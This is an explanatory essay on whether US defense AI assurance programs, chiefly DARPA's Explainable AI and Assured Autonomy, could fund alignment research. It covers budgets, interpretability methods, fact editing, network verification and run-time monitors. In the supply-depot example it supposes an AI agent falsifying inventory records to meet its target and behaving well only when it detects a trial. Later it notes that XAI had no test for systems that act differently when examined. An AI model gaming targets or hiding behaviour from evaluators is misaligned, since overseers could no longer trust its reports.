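# Defense AI assurance programs as hosts for alignment research

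## Alignment, assurance and what a research host must provide

The US Department of Defense, which official documents from 2026 call the Department of War, pays for research into whether people can understand, test and rely on AI systems. Much of this work falls under AI assurance, which means producing evidence that a given AI system will behave acceptably in a given use. Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than their overseers, pursue what people intend. The two overlap enough that defense money could plausibly pay for some alignment research, as military money once paid for part of climate modeling. Whether it could do so for decades depends on practical matters such as who picks the research questions and how long a program runs.

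### A drone's classifier and an agent with an open task

A drone might carry an image classifier, software that labels aerial pictures with words such as "truck", "tank" or "bus". The goal, the right label for each picture, is easy to specify. An assurance team counts the classifier's errors on pictures with known answers, then repeats the count in fog, at dusk and with a different camera. The team also tries roofs painted with patterns meant to fool the software. This tests adversarial robustness, meaning correct behavior when someone manipulates the inputs or the training data. The results give an official grounds to approve this classifier, on this drone, for this kind of mission. If the mission changes, the team has to gather new evidence.

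A general AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself. Suppose a staff officer tells one to keep forty supply depots stocked at the lowest cost and gives it access to the ordering system and the inventory database. Nobody can list beforehand everything the officer wants. The agent could save money by cancelling stock that matters only in an emergency. It could also hit its target by editing the inventory figures, and if its training rewarded records that looked good, it would have learned to do this. Trials help less than they did with the drone, because an agent that can tell a trial from real use may behave well only in the trial.

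Alignment research tries to change the AI agent itself, or at least to find out what goals it has. It includes work on training, on interpretability (methods for finding out how an AI system arrives at its outputs), and on how officers could check plans that are too long or too clever for them to follow.

An agent might be perfectly aligned without anyone having the evidence to show it. An engineer can also sometimes provide assurance for a badly aligned agent, for instance by limiting it to a read-only copy of the database. A military buyer can often accept the restricted agent, but alignment researchers worry about agents that are too capable to restrict, or so useful that people stop restricting them.

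### The possible American hosts

A host here means an institution that funds a line of research and protects it over time, whatever its own reasons. The best-known candidate is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which dates from 1958 and had an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to DARPA. The agency runs no laboratories. It contracts research out to universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

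The armed services have research bodies, including the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Test offices run or oversee test and evaluation, the formal trials used to determine whether a system works and is fit for use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a separate account in the defense appropriations act. A test office needs good methods for judging AI, but that doesn't mean it will pay someone for ten years to invent them.

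Some possible hosts are outside the department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civil agency, but has a national-security mandate. It works with DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) on AI Forge, a program NSF announced in 2026. The intelligence community has the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, modeled on DARPA.

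### Budget categories, programs and the people who run them

The department sorts its research spending by the character of the work, and only the first three categories could include alignment research. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions.

Category 6.1, basic research, is systematic study toward fundamental knowledge with no specific process or product in mind. The field of study must still relate to long-term national security needs. Category 6.2, applied research, is the search for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need" and does not include developing a system. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, covers components and prototypes that engineers test in the field or in simulation. A 6.3 project must be directly relevant to an identified military need and should aim to move out of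 research and into the acquisition process.

For the depot agent, a 6.1 project might study why training sometimes produces systems that game their targets. A 6.2 project might look for ways to detect the problem in planning software generally, and a 6.3 project would build a detector into a prototype and run it in an exercise. Users decide more of the work as it gets closer to them.

Basic research (6.1) is the smallest of the three categories and is shrinking. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists the fiscal year 2027 request as $2.1 billion for 6.1 (down from $2.7 billion in 2025), $6.1 billion for 6.2 and $17.4 billion for 6.3. The department attributes part of the fall in the combined total to moving $1.5 billion out of "underperforming and non-defense-specific research", and much alignment theory could count as non-defense-specific. Still, universities received nearly half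 of the basic research money in 2022, and the department supplies 46 percent of federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

DARPA spends in all three categories through programs, which are research efforts with a fixed goal, a budget and an end date. Fisher (2021), in *Serving as a DARPA PM*, gives an insider's account of how one starts. A program manager, usually a scientist on leave from a university or company, arrives with an idea and develops it by answering a standard list of questions: what is new in the approach, who would care if it succeeded, how much it will cost, and what the "exams" along the way will be. The manager then has thirty minutes to present the idea to DARPA's leadership and thirty more to answer questions.

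If the leaders agree, the manager publishes a call for proposals and picks the teams with help from government experts. DARPA calls the people on these teams performers. The manager then visits them, tracks their progress, connects them with one another and drops approaches that no longer look promising.

Fisher's own program, HACMS, shows what this can achieve. It cost $80 million over four and a half years and pursued formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, at a time when many thought them fit only for toy problems. In 2017 professional attackers with inside access to part of a Boeing helicopter's mission computer tried and failed to break out of that part and disrupt the flight. Fisher had managed only the first half of the program and had left long before the test. Fisher was writing to recruit academics to the job, so the enthusiasm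 should be discounted somewhat, but the helicopter test is a concrete result.

### Five conditions

A program that sponsors a four-year project well may still be a poor host for a research field. A host for alignment research would have to provide lasting funding, freedom to choose questions, freedom to publish, continuity of people, and results that others can use.

Lasting funding means continued funding for a particular line of research, and an agency's total budget is a poor guide to that. The Congressional Research Service calculates that DARPA's budget, in constant 2021 dollars, was $3.59 billion in 1996 and $3.50 billion in 2021. That is remarkably stable for a government agency, but a team in its fourth year cannot tell from it whether it will be funded for a fifth.

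Freedom to choose questions matters in alignment research because the field has not yet settled on its central problems. A team may discover halfway through a project that the property it promised to measure is the wrong one. At DARPA, program managers define the challenges and milestones, so the team must persuade one person. That can be quick, since the manager may select projects without peer review. At the National Science Foundation, managers generally inherit existing programs and rely on review panels' rankings. An unusual idea may do better at DARPA if the program manager shares it.

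One reason to publish alignment research is that outsiders find mistakes, as in any science. Another is that private companies build the most capable AI systems, and a method for aligning those systems does little good if the companies' engineers cannot read it. US policy uses the term "fundamental research" for work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share without restriction, and researchers' freedom to publish depends largely on whether their contract falls into that category.

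DARPA has poor staff continuity by design. Managers generally stay three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave every year. Fisher defends the practice because nobody stays long enough to build an empire, and people work faster when they know their time is limited. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service reply that the agency forgets what it has learned and pays for the same work twice. The critics' point seems weightier for alignment, since a field that is trying many approaches needs somebody who remembers why the earlier ones failed. Performers could preserve that knowledge, but only if they have funding between programs.

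Finally, others must be able to use the results. Open software, data sets, proofs and trained students are useful outside the program, whereas a detector tuned to one secret sensor helps only its owner. HACMS did this well. Its researchers built an open-source drone, and when DARPA invited anyone at a 2021 hacking conference to break into it wirelessly, nobody succeeded.

These conditions conflict. A 6.3 project has a prospective user and is funded from the largest of the three budgets, but an identified military need limits the questions researchers can study. A 6.1 project gives them more freedom to choose questions, but there is much less money to compete for.

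### Why the length of the wait matters

If AI systems that outdo people at most mental work arrive in two or three years, alignment researchers will need money quickly, and it will hardly matter whether a host can last for thirty. If the wait is long, durability matters more than speed. Donors move on to other causes, companies favor work that helps the next product, and a student who enters the field today may spend a whole career in it before such systems exist. Over that time, the field would need a host that keeps employing researchers when the subject is out of fashion.

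A long wait is a fair reason to save money on research tied to one network design, because work done now may concern the wrong kind of machine. It is a weaker reason to save money on training people, or on general methods for checking a system that knows more than its examiner.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland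 and Halstead, estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take roughly a working year would require seven doublings, or 28 to 32 months. This is a simple extrapolation, not the project's own forecast, and a system able to do a year-long task might still fall short of the institute's definition of AGI. The institute has noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, nobody can rule out a long wait, and hosts matter most in that case.

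### Who pays for alignment now

Little of the money requested for defense AI is for research. The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for linking command systems across the services, of which $46.0 billion is for computing infrastructure and $2.2 billion is for AI research and development, according to the Department of War. The 2026 request for autonomy was similarly concentrated, with $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion going to unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

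The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives a narrower count that is better for this purpose, based on agencies' yearly reports of their AI research and development. DARPA and the rest of the department together reported $753.8 million for 2025 and requested $582.1 million for 2026. The real decline may be smaller, because the 2025 figure includes $100 million of one-time supplemental money and actual spending on information technology research tends to exceed requests.

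The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest from mid-2026 on the forum LessWrong, is the most convenient overview of philanthropic funding. Many of its figures are its compiler's best guesses, and it may count some money twice. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. Its published running total rose from $89 million at the end of that year to $266 million in June 2026. The bulletin lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder, and its compiler expects Coefficient to more than double its 2025 giving.

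Civil governments and companies also pay for outside research, sometimes through the same fund. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. UK AISI reports that the total is now £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's share appears to be the $7.5 million grant in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. At the exchange rate those two figures imply, the whole project is worth about $36 million.

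| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $323.9 million (estimated) | $241.8 million (requested) | AI research of every kind; National Science and Technology Council |
| Rest of the defense department | $429.9 million (estimated) | $340.3 million (requested) | The same |
| National Science Foundation | $549.4 million (estimated) | $412.0 million (requested) | The same |
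| NIST | $47.1 million (estimated) | $47.8 million (requested) | The same |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June | Reducing risks from AI, including work other than alignment; *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | No figure | Up to $100 million | Planned giving, AI safety among its causes; same bulletin |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No figure | $20–40 million | Planned grants, mostly on extinction-level risk from AI; same bulletin |
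| The Alignment Project | Over £15 million at launch | £27 million in total | Alignment research only, cumulative; UK AISI |

The rows measure different things. The government's AI category includes work on perception, planning and efficiency, with no separate line for assurance, let alone alignment. The philanthropic rows include policy work and training courses. The table omits AI companies' spending on in-house alignment research, which may well be the largest sum.

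With those cautions, defense AI research looks less overwhelming than the headline budgets suggest. Philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026 probably totals several hundred million dollars, the same order of magnitude as the defense department's whole AI research category. Defense stands out for the size of its individual commitments. HACMS cost more than twice what the Alignment Project has raised from all its partners for its first 60 grants and any later ones. It also cost more than twice the roughly $30 million that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, secured from several funders in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

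Defense priorities shift too, even when an agency's total budget is steady. Between the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request, DARPA's funding for AI research falls by a quarter, while its funding for electronics research grows from $730.8 million to just over $1 billion.

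## DARPA's Explainable AI program, from call to toolkit

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid research teams to build machine-learning systems that could explain their outputs to people. It went through every stage of a typical DARPA program, so it is a fair guide to what a research group can expect from the agency. One of its contracts also helped pay for interpretability research that a philanthropic alignment grant was supporting at the same time.

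### A year of preparation

DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers and comparing possible strategies before it asked for proposals, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The paper is a retrospective by the program's two successive managers, the head of its evaluation team and a technical adviser. They were judging their own work, though they are fairly frank about what went wrong.

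Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could read, so an engineer could print out the steps. Neural networks learn their own internal representations from data, which makes them more effective but harder to explain. DARPA wanted to help the people who had to act on a system's outputs, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in a mass of video and other data, with many false alarms, or an operator deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission its designers had not planned for. Gunning's slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), list what such a person wants to know: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

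Alignment researchers ask some of the same questions, but usually for a developer or auditor who needs to know what goals a system has. DARPA had in mind a user with a task to finish, and that affected which methods it funded and how it tested them.

### The terms of the call

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016, met bidders the next day and accepted proposals until November 1. It asked most teams to build an "explainable learner", a machine-learning model with an interface that presents its explanations. It wanted at least one team to summarize psychological theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model that would predict how well a given explanation would work. A government evaluator would test the results.

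For the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it had proposed itself. For the remaining 30 months, all teams would work on common problems set by the evaluator. Teams had to send DARPA monthly progress reports, have at least one site visit a year, attend six program reviews and, at the end, deliver their software with its source code.

The publication terms were generous. DARPA expected that bidders could meet its goals with fundamental research, and did not anticipate restricting publication of that research. Bidders would need written permission to publish other work, with four weeks allowed for review. The agency also strongly encouraged open-source licensing.

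DARPA was stricter about which questions teams could study. It excluded research that would mainly bring gradual improvement. Teams could study related subjects, such as how a system might model its user's beliefs, only if they showed that the work would help explain a machine-learning model to an end user.

Gunning told bidders to expect eight to twelve learner teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, not counting the psychologists and the evaluator.

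### Eleven learner teams and one team of psychologists

Work began in May 2017. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Universities led seven of the eleven learner teams, and companies and research institutes led the rest. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) described the teams' approaches after about a year of work. Several teams used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

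| Team leader | Source of the explanations | Early test problems |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Additional networks trained to explain; networks built from visible modules | Driving, strategy games, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained model, used to build a cause-and-effect model of it | Atari games, pedestrian detection |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Graphs that break a scene or task into its parts | Camera networks, robots in virtual reality |
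| Oregon State University | A second network that condenses each decision into a few features | Real-time strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center | A cognitive model linking learned behavior to terms people use | Simulated drone missions |
| Carnegie Mellon University | New forms of reinforcement learning; tracing behavior back to training data | Atari games, simulated driving, service robots |
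| SRI International | Mechanisms that pick out the evidence for an answer | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Matching single neurons to concepts | Questions about images and video |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Models that combine logic with probability | Recognizing activities in video and text |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models that mimic complex ones | Social media, news, images |
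| Rutgers University | Choosing the examples that best teach a user how the model decides | Images, text, film events |

### Three routes to an explanation

DARPA had suggested three broad strategies in the call and could point to published examples of each, so the teams were extending a young field.

Some teams used interpretable models, which people can read directly, so they need no separate explanation. A Bayesian rule list, for example, is a short series of if-then rules learned from data, and one early version predicted strokes. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate than neural networks, which is why people use neural networks even though they are harder to interpret.

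Deep explanation keeps the neural network. Researchers change its training so that its parts correspond to things people recognize, or look for such parts in a network that is already trained. They can also train a second network to write explanations of the first. This work often produces saliency maps, which highlight the areas of a picture that mattered most to the output.

With model induction, researchers treat the system as a black box. They vary the inputs, watch the outputs and fit a simple model to the pattern. If a classifier stops labeling an image "truck" whenever someone covers the wheels, the wheels probably mattered. This works on almost any system, but the result is an approximation and may be wrong about inputs nobody tried. DARPA also suggested that teams might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations. These may be good enough for an analyst in a hurry,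 but they are nearly useless for alignment because a system with a bad goal could come with an equally plausible story.

The program also began from the assumption that there is a tradeoff between accuracy and explainability. Gunning drew this tradeoff as a graph and labeled it notional. Later results weakened the assumption somewhat. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide deck by Turek, the program's second manager, described a Berkeley technique that corrects some of a classifier's mistakes by comparing the evidence behind a prediction with the evidence the classifier used in training. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on a set of bird pictures and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. These are small gains on narrow tasks, but they show that an explanation method need not make a classifier less accurate.

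### Network dissection, step by step

The Raytheon BBN team, which included MIT researchers, wanted a system that could call something a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. That required knowing which parts of a network respond to wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had already described a method, developed at MIT, for finding those parts.

An image network has layers, and each layer contains many units. A unit scans the whole picture and produces an activation map, a grid of numbers for how strongly it responds at each place. Bau and colleagues assembled images with labels, mostly down to the pixel, for 1,197 concepts ranging from colors and textures to objects and scenes. They then did the following for every unit:

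1. They ran all the images through the network and found the threshold T that the unit's activation a exceeds in only 0.5 percent of places, so that P(a > T) = 0.005.
2. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the labeled image and marked the region M where the unit was above its threshold.
3. They compared M with the region L that carries the label for a concept, adding up the pixels over all the images: score = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. This is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together.
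4. They counted the unit as a detector for the concept if the score was above 0.04. If several concepts qualified, they kept the one with the highest score.

Suppose that across the collection, a unit is above its threshold on 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 14,000, and the two overlap on 4,000. Together they cover 20,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000/20,000, or 0.2, and the unit counts as a lamp detector.

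A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size would pass if they shared about 8 percent of their pixels. Bau and colleagues reported that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels, using units whose meaning earlier raters had agreed on. In the last layer tested in one network, raters accepted 71 percent of the method's labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, so the method did much better with objects than with simple colors and textures.

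Bau and colleagues found that single units match far more distinct human concepts than random blends of units do. Earlier research had suggested that any random blend would match some concept, in which case labeling single units would mean little. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the outputs of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a blend of them all. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could reverse it, and a network adjusted in this way would classify pictures exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, a change that nobody could have learned about from the network's accuracy.

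The method can only find concepts that somebody has labeled. A unit that responded to an unlabeled feature would score badly and look meaningless. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, who may be looking for a concept nobody expected. Even a match shows only when a unit responds, not whether the network uses the response in its decision.

### What the user studies found

DARPA used experiments to judge how well explanations helped people. Gunning and Aha described a standard set of comparisons among the system with explanations, the same system without them, a version with partial explanations, and a conventional baseline system.

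About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The total combines many separate studies of different systems, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment of that size would be.

The Naval Research Laboratory's team, led by Eric Vorm, developed an "explanation scoring system" to judge this work in the final year. The system scored the design of each user study, including the task, the participants, the hypothesis and the analysis, rather than the explanations themselves. The scores helped the managers decide which studies to believe, but did not show which kind of explanation worked best.

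Oregon State's studies are the most instructive. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple game, controlling a tank and choosing which of four areas to attack. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected, some saw both, and some saw no explanations. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it and, at the end of a two-hour session, wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

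Only the people who had both explanations wrote significantly better accounts than those who had none. The reward bars helped with predictions more than the saliency maps did, but every group's success varied widely from one decision to the next. There was no evidence that anyone improved with practice.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of the game, so they then built a new agent that plans ahead using an explicit model. In a study of 22 people, those who saw explanations based on such a model made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the other group. The researchers next noticed that participants had to invent their own method of investigation, so they provided one adapted from the US Army's after-action review, in which people set out what should have happened, what did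 happen and why.

Everyone had access to the same explanations, but participants who followed this procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The participants were experienced gamers without AI training, and the agent played one small game, so the result may not carry over to an AI system whose flaws nobody has listed. The project is still encouraging evidence about DARPA, because it continued after a disappointing first result and the team had the time and freedom to change its question twice.

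Turek's other lessons from the studies were that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough to need them, and that they helped most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of reading them could also make people perform worse. Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on examples that explained how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition itself, which suggests that understanding a system and knowing whether it is right are different skills.

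Berkeley also built a driving system that took advice from people in the form of written rules and changed its behavior to follow them. Turek reported that this made the system safer and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone. Being able to correct a system is closer to the central concern of alignment than being able to get explanations from it. The gain in trust is harder to interpret, because someone who has seen a car obey one instruction may trust it in situations the instruction does not cover. DARPA's stated aim was appropriate trust, which sometimes requires users to trust a system less.

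### What the managers gave up, and what they left behind

DARPA never carried out its plan to test all the systems on common problems. Gunning and colleagues wrote that exploring many approaches across many kinds of problem soon looked more valuable. The change was probably sensible, since a system that explains drone missions has little in common with one that answers questions about films. But after four years of work by eleven teams, DARPA had no direct comparison of its three strategies for later researchers to use.

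The psychologists were supposed to deliver the computational model of explanation after 24 months and then check its predictions against the other teams' results. The effort failed, and the managers concluded that it had been "a bridge too far". The psychologists instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation changes a user's understanding, performance and trust, and the evaluators used these to design better studies. Without a model that could predict what would help people, every new explanation method still needed its own experiment.

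Gunning left in 2019, at the program's midpoint, and Turek, who had joined DARPA the year before, took over. Such handovers are routine at DARPA because appointments are short, and the program continued until 2021. When it ended, the managers put its code, papers and reports into a public XAI Toolkit, all of which outsiders could use without a clearance or a contract. Few military research programs leave their results in such a convenient form.

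### From labeled units to edited facts

Network dissection began outside DARPA. When Bau and colleagues published the method in April 2017, a month before the XAI teams began work, they credited the National Science Foundation, several companies and a faculty fellowship for basic research, which the Defense Department's Basic Research Office sponsored and the Office of Naval Research funded. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) acknowledged XAI contract FA8750-18-C-0004 in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer treatment of the method.

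The same contract number appears in the acknowledgments of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), a well-known paper on where language models store facts. Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They intervened on its internal states and found that the decisive ones for recalling a fact were in the middle layers, just after the model had processed the name of the fact's subject.

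They then treated a matrix of weights W in one such layer as a kind of memory that takes in a vector k representing the subject and returns a vector carrying the fact. To replace the fact, they calculated a new output v and added a small correction Δ to the matrix, so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. When they inserted the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model described him as a physician in several contexts, but it did not change the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan.

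They repeated this with 7,500 false facts. The model almost always rated the new fact as more likely than the true one, and did so 96.4 percent of the time when they reworded the prompt. It still answered correctly about related subjects 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before any editing. After ordinary retraining on the new fact, it answered correctly about related subjects 40.4 percent of the time.

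This is stronger evidence than network dissection could give, because the researchers changed a specific part of the model and its behavior changed as predicted. The method is still far from being able to edit a goal. It changes one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues had not investigated other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or spatial knowledge.

Besides XAI, the researchers acknowledged funding from another DARPA program, SAIL-ON, and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. They also thanked three people whose advice, financial support and encouragement had made the project possible, including Bill Ferguson, who had led the Raytheon BBN team. Nobody can divide the credit precisely, but DARPA seems to have helped keep a promising line of research going. Its contract also seems to have been loose enough for the researchers to move from image networks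 to GPT models, which did not exist when DARPA wrote the call.

Researchers have also used the editing method since the program ended. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a language model whose internal design differs from GPT's. Research on one kind of network can become worthless when engineers adopt another, but at least part of this method carried over. DARPA returned to the subject in 2026 with the interpretability challenges in AI Forge.

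### Alignment research under another name

In the closing pages of a retrospective, Gunning and colleagues recalled that in 2015 the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming AI apocalypse. By 2021, they wrote, the apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". This passing remark did not set policy, but it is useful evidence of what the managers believed after spending four years paying for research that included work an alignment donor also wanted.

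A defense program can host alignment research without sharing the researchers' fears about AI. Researchers who need to understand neural networks can take money from an agency that wants to help intelligence analysts, provided that both want the same experiment. This arrangement may last longer than one based on agreement about AI risk, since opinions about that risk change quickly and the military will need to understand its software regardless.

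The drawback is that the host's reasons also determine what gets left out. DARPA's measures of a good explanation covered users' satisfaction, their understanding, their performance, whether they trusted the system appropriately and, as "extra credit", whether they could correct it. A false but persuasive explanation could score well on satisfaction. The tests of understanding would catch some false explanations, because misled users would make bad predictions, but only in situations the researchers had thought to test. The design did not address systems that behave differently when examined, and managers who regarded that danger as a distant curiosity had little reason to add a test for it.

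Turek's 2021 slides do use the word "alignment", though in a narrower sense. He asked how to evaluate a decision when there is no right answer, such as in an emergency where every option will hurt someone. He proposed giving the same scenarios to trusted human decision-makers and an AI system, describing each one's responses as a set of attributes, and measuring how closely the system's profile matches the humans'. This comes nearer to testing whether a system pursues what people intend, and it gives the military its own reason to fund the work. But the method depends on people whose judgment is good enough to serve as the reference, and alignment researchers expect to lose that reference as systems become more capable than their overseers.

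## Programs that seek mathematical guarantees: Assured Autonomy, AIQ and CLARA

A mathematical proof, unlike the XAI user studies, can cover every situation in a defined set, including those nobody has tested. DARPA has sought such guarantees in three programs. Assured Autonomy dealt with vehicles that have learned components, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) deals with generative AI, and CLARA aims to combine machine learning with logical reasoning.

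Serious accidents are rare, so it would take a very long time to show through driving alone that a self-driving vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, slides for prospective bidders, quoted a RAND estimate of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA (2017), announcing the Assured Autonomy program that August, argued that it offers very little confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

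Existing safety standards also assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy* calls the new program's goal "continual assurance". At the design stage, engineers would show provisionally that a system was safe and worked correctly. They would then keep checking as the system and its surroundings changed. One group of teams worked on proofs and tests for the design stage, another on monitors for the system in operation, and another on assurance cases that update with new evidence. Other teams supplied the vehicles. Neema, the program manager, planned 48 months of work, starting in 2018.

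### Proving that a network stays within bounds

To verify a neural network f, an engineer defines a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, then tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A test checks only one x at a time. For a taxiing aircraft, X might contain every sensor reading possible within two meters of the centerline, and Y every steering command that brings the aircraft back toward the centerline.

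A tiny network is enough to show the difficulty. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The cheapest method carries ranges of numbers through the network:

1. Since x is between 0 and 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x are between −1 and 1.
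2. ReLU removes the negative part, so each of the two terms is between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum is therefore between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the attempt fails, even though the claim is true. The method added two maximums that cannot occur at the same time, because the first term reaches 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = 0.

The engineer can fix this by splitting X at x = 0.5. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first term is zero and the second is between 0 and 1. In the upper half, the terms swap roles. Either way y is between 0 and 1, which proves the claim.

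One split was enough for a network with two ReLU units, but larger networks may need far more. Each unit is either on, passing its number through, or off, and once it's known which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, which is 4 for two units, 1,024 for ten and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Splitting the inputs instead has the same problem, because halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2ᵈ regions, and even a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

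Good verification tools skip most of these cases, because many units stay on or stay off throughout a small region and a rough bound can settle many cases at once. How many they can skip depends on the network and the claim. A tool may prove the claim, find an input that breaks it, or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the engineer learns nothing new about whether the network is safe.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems to the Systems Engineering Lifecycle* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), a review with a co-author at the Army Research Laboratory, concluded that this explosion of cases makes formal methods hard to scale. According to Neema's slides, existing methods could handle systems described by about ten quantities, with no learned components. The target for the last phase was 100 quantities and four to six complex learned components.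 These targets were illustrative, and each bidding team had to propose its own measures.

The program also helped establish a field around the problem. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a summary of the program's work, lists a neural-network verification competition and workshops on AI safety among its products. In such competitions, rival tools try to prove or disprove the same claims about the same networks, a kind of direct comparison that XAI never made. Entrants often try to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the output, a result called a robustness certificate.

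### Monitors and assurance cases

A proof about the inputs in X does not cover inputs outside X. If fog covers the camera or the airfield uses unfamiliar markings, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. Assured Autonomy therefore funded run-time monitors, software that watches a system while it operates.

Some monitors enforce a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles. Others measure whether incoming data still resemble the training data. If a monitor detects trouble, it can hand control to a simpler program that stops the vehicle or steers it out of danger. A monitor doesn't depend on how the neural network reaches its decisions, so a small monitor can supervise a very large network. Monitors use computing power that the vehicle needs for other things, and Neema's target was to cut that overhead from 50 percent of the system's normal resource use in the first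 phase to 10 percent in the last.

An assurance case combines the proofs, tests and monitors into one argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the main claim is that an aircraft will not leave the taxiway. An engineer might support it as follows:

- The vision network estimates the distance from the centerline to within half a meter, provided that the camera's pictures resemble those used in training. The evidence is a large set of simulated and real test runs.
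- The steering controller keeps the aircraft within two meters of the centerline, provided that the estimate is accurate to half a meter. The evidence is a proof.
- The pavement extends at least five meters beyond the aircraft's wheels on each side when it is on the centerline. The evidence is a survey of the airfield.

The second claim has the form of a contract, a guarantee about a component's output that holds as long as its inputs meet a condition. Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, used contracts of this kind. Engineers can check that the contracts fit together without analyzing the whole aircraft at once. If they replace the vision network, they need to re-establish only the first claim.

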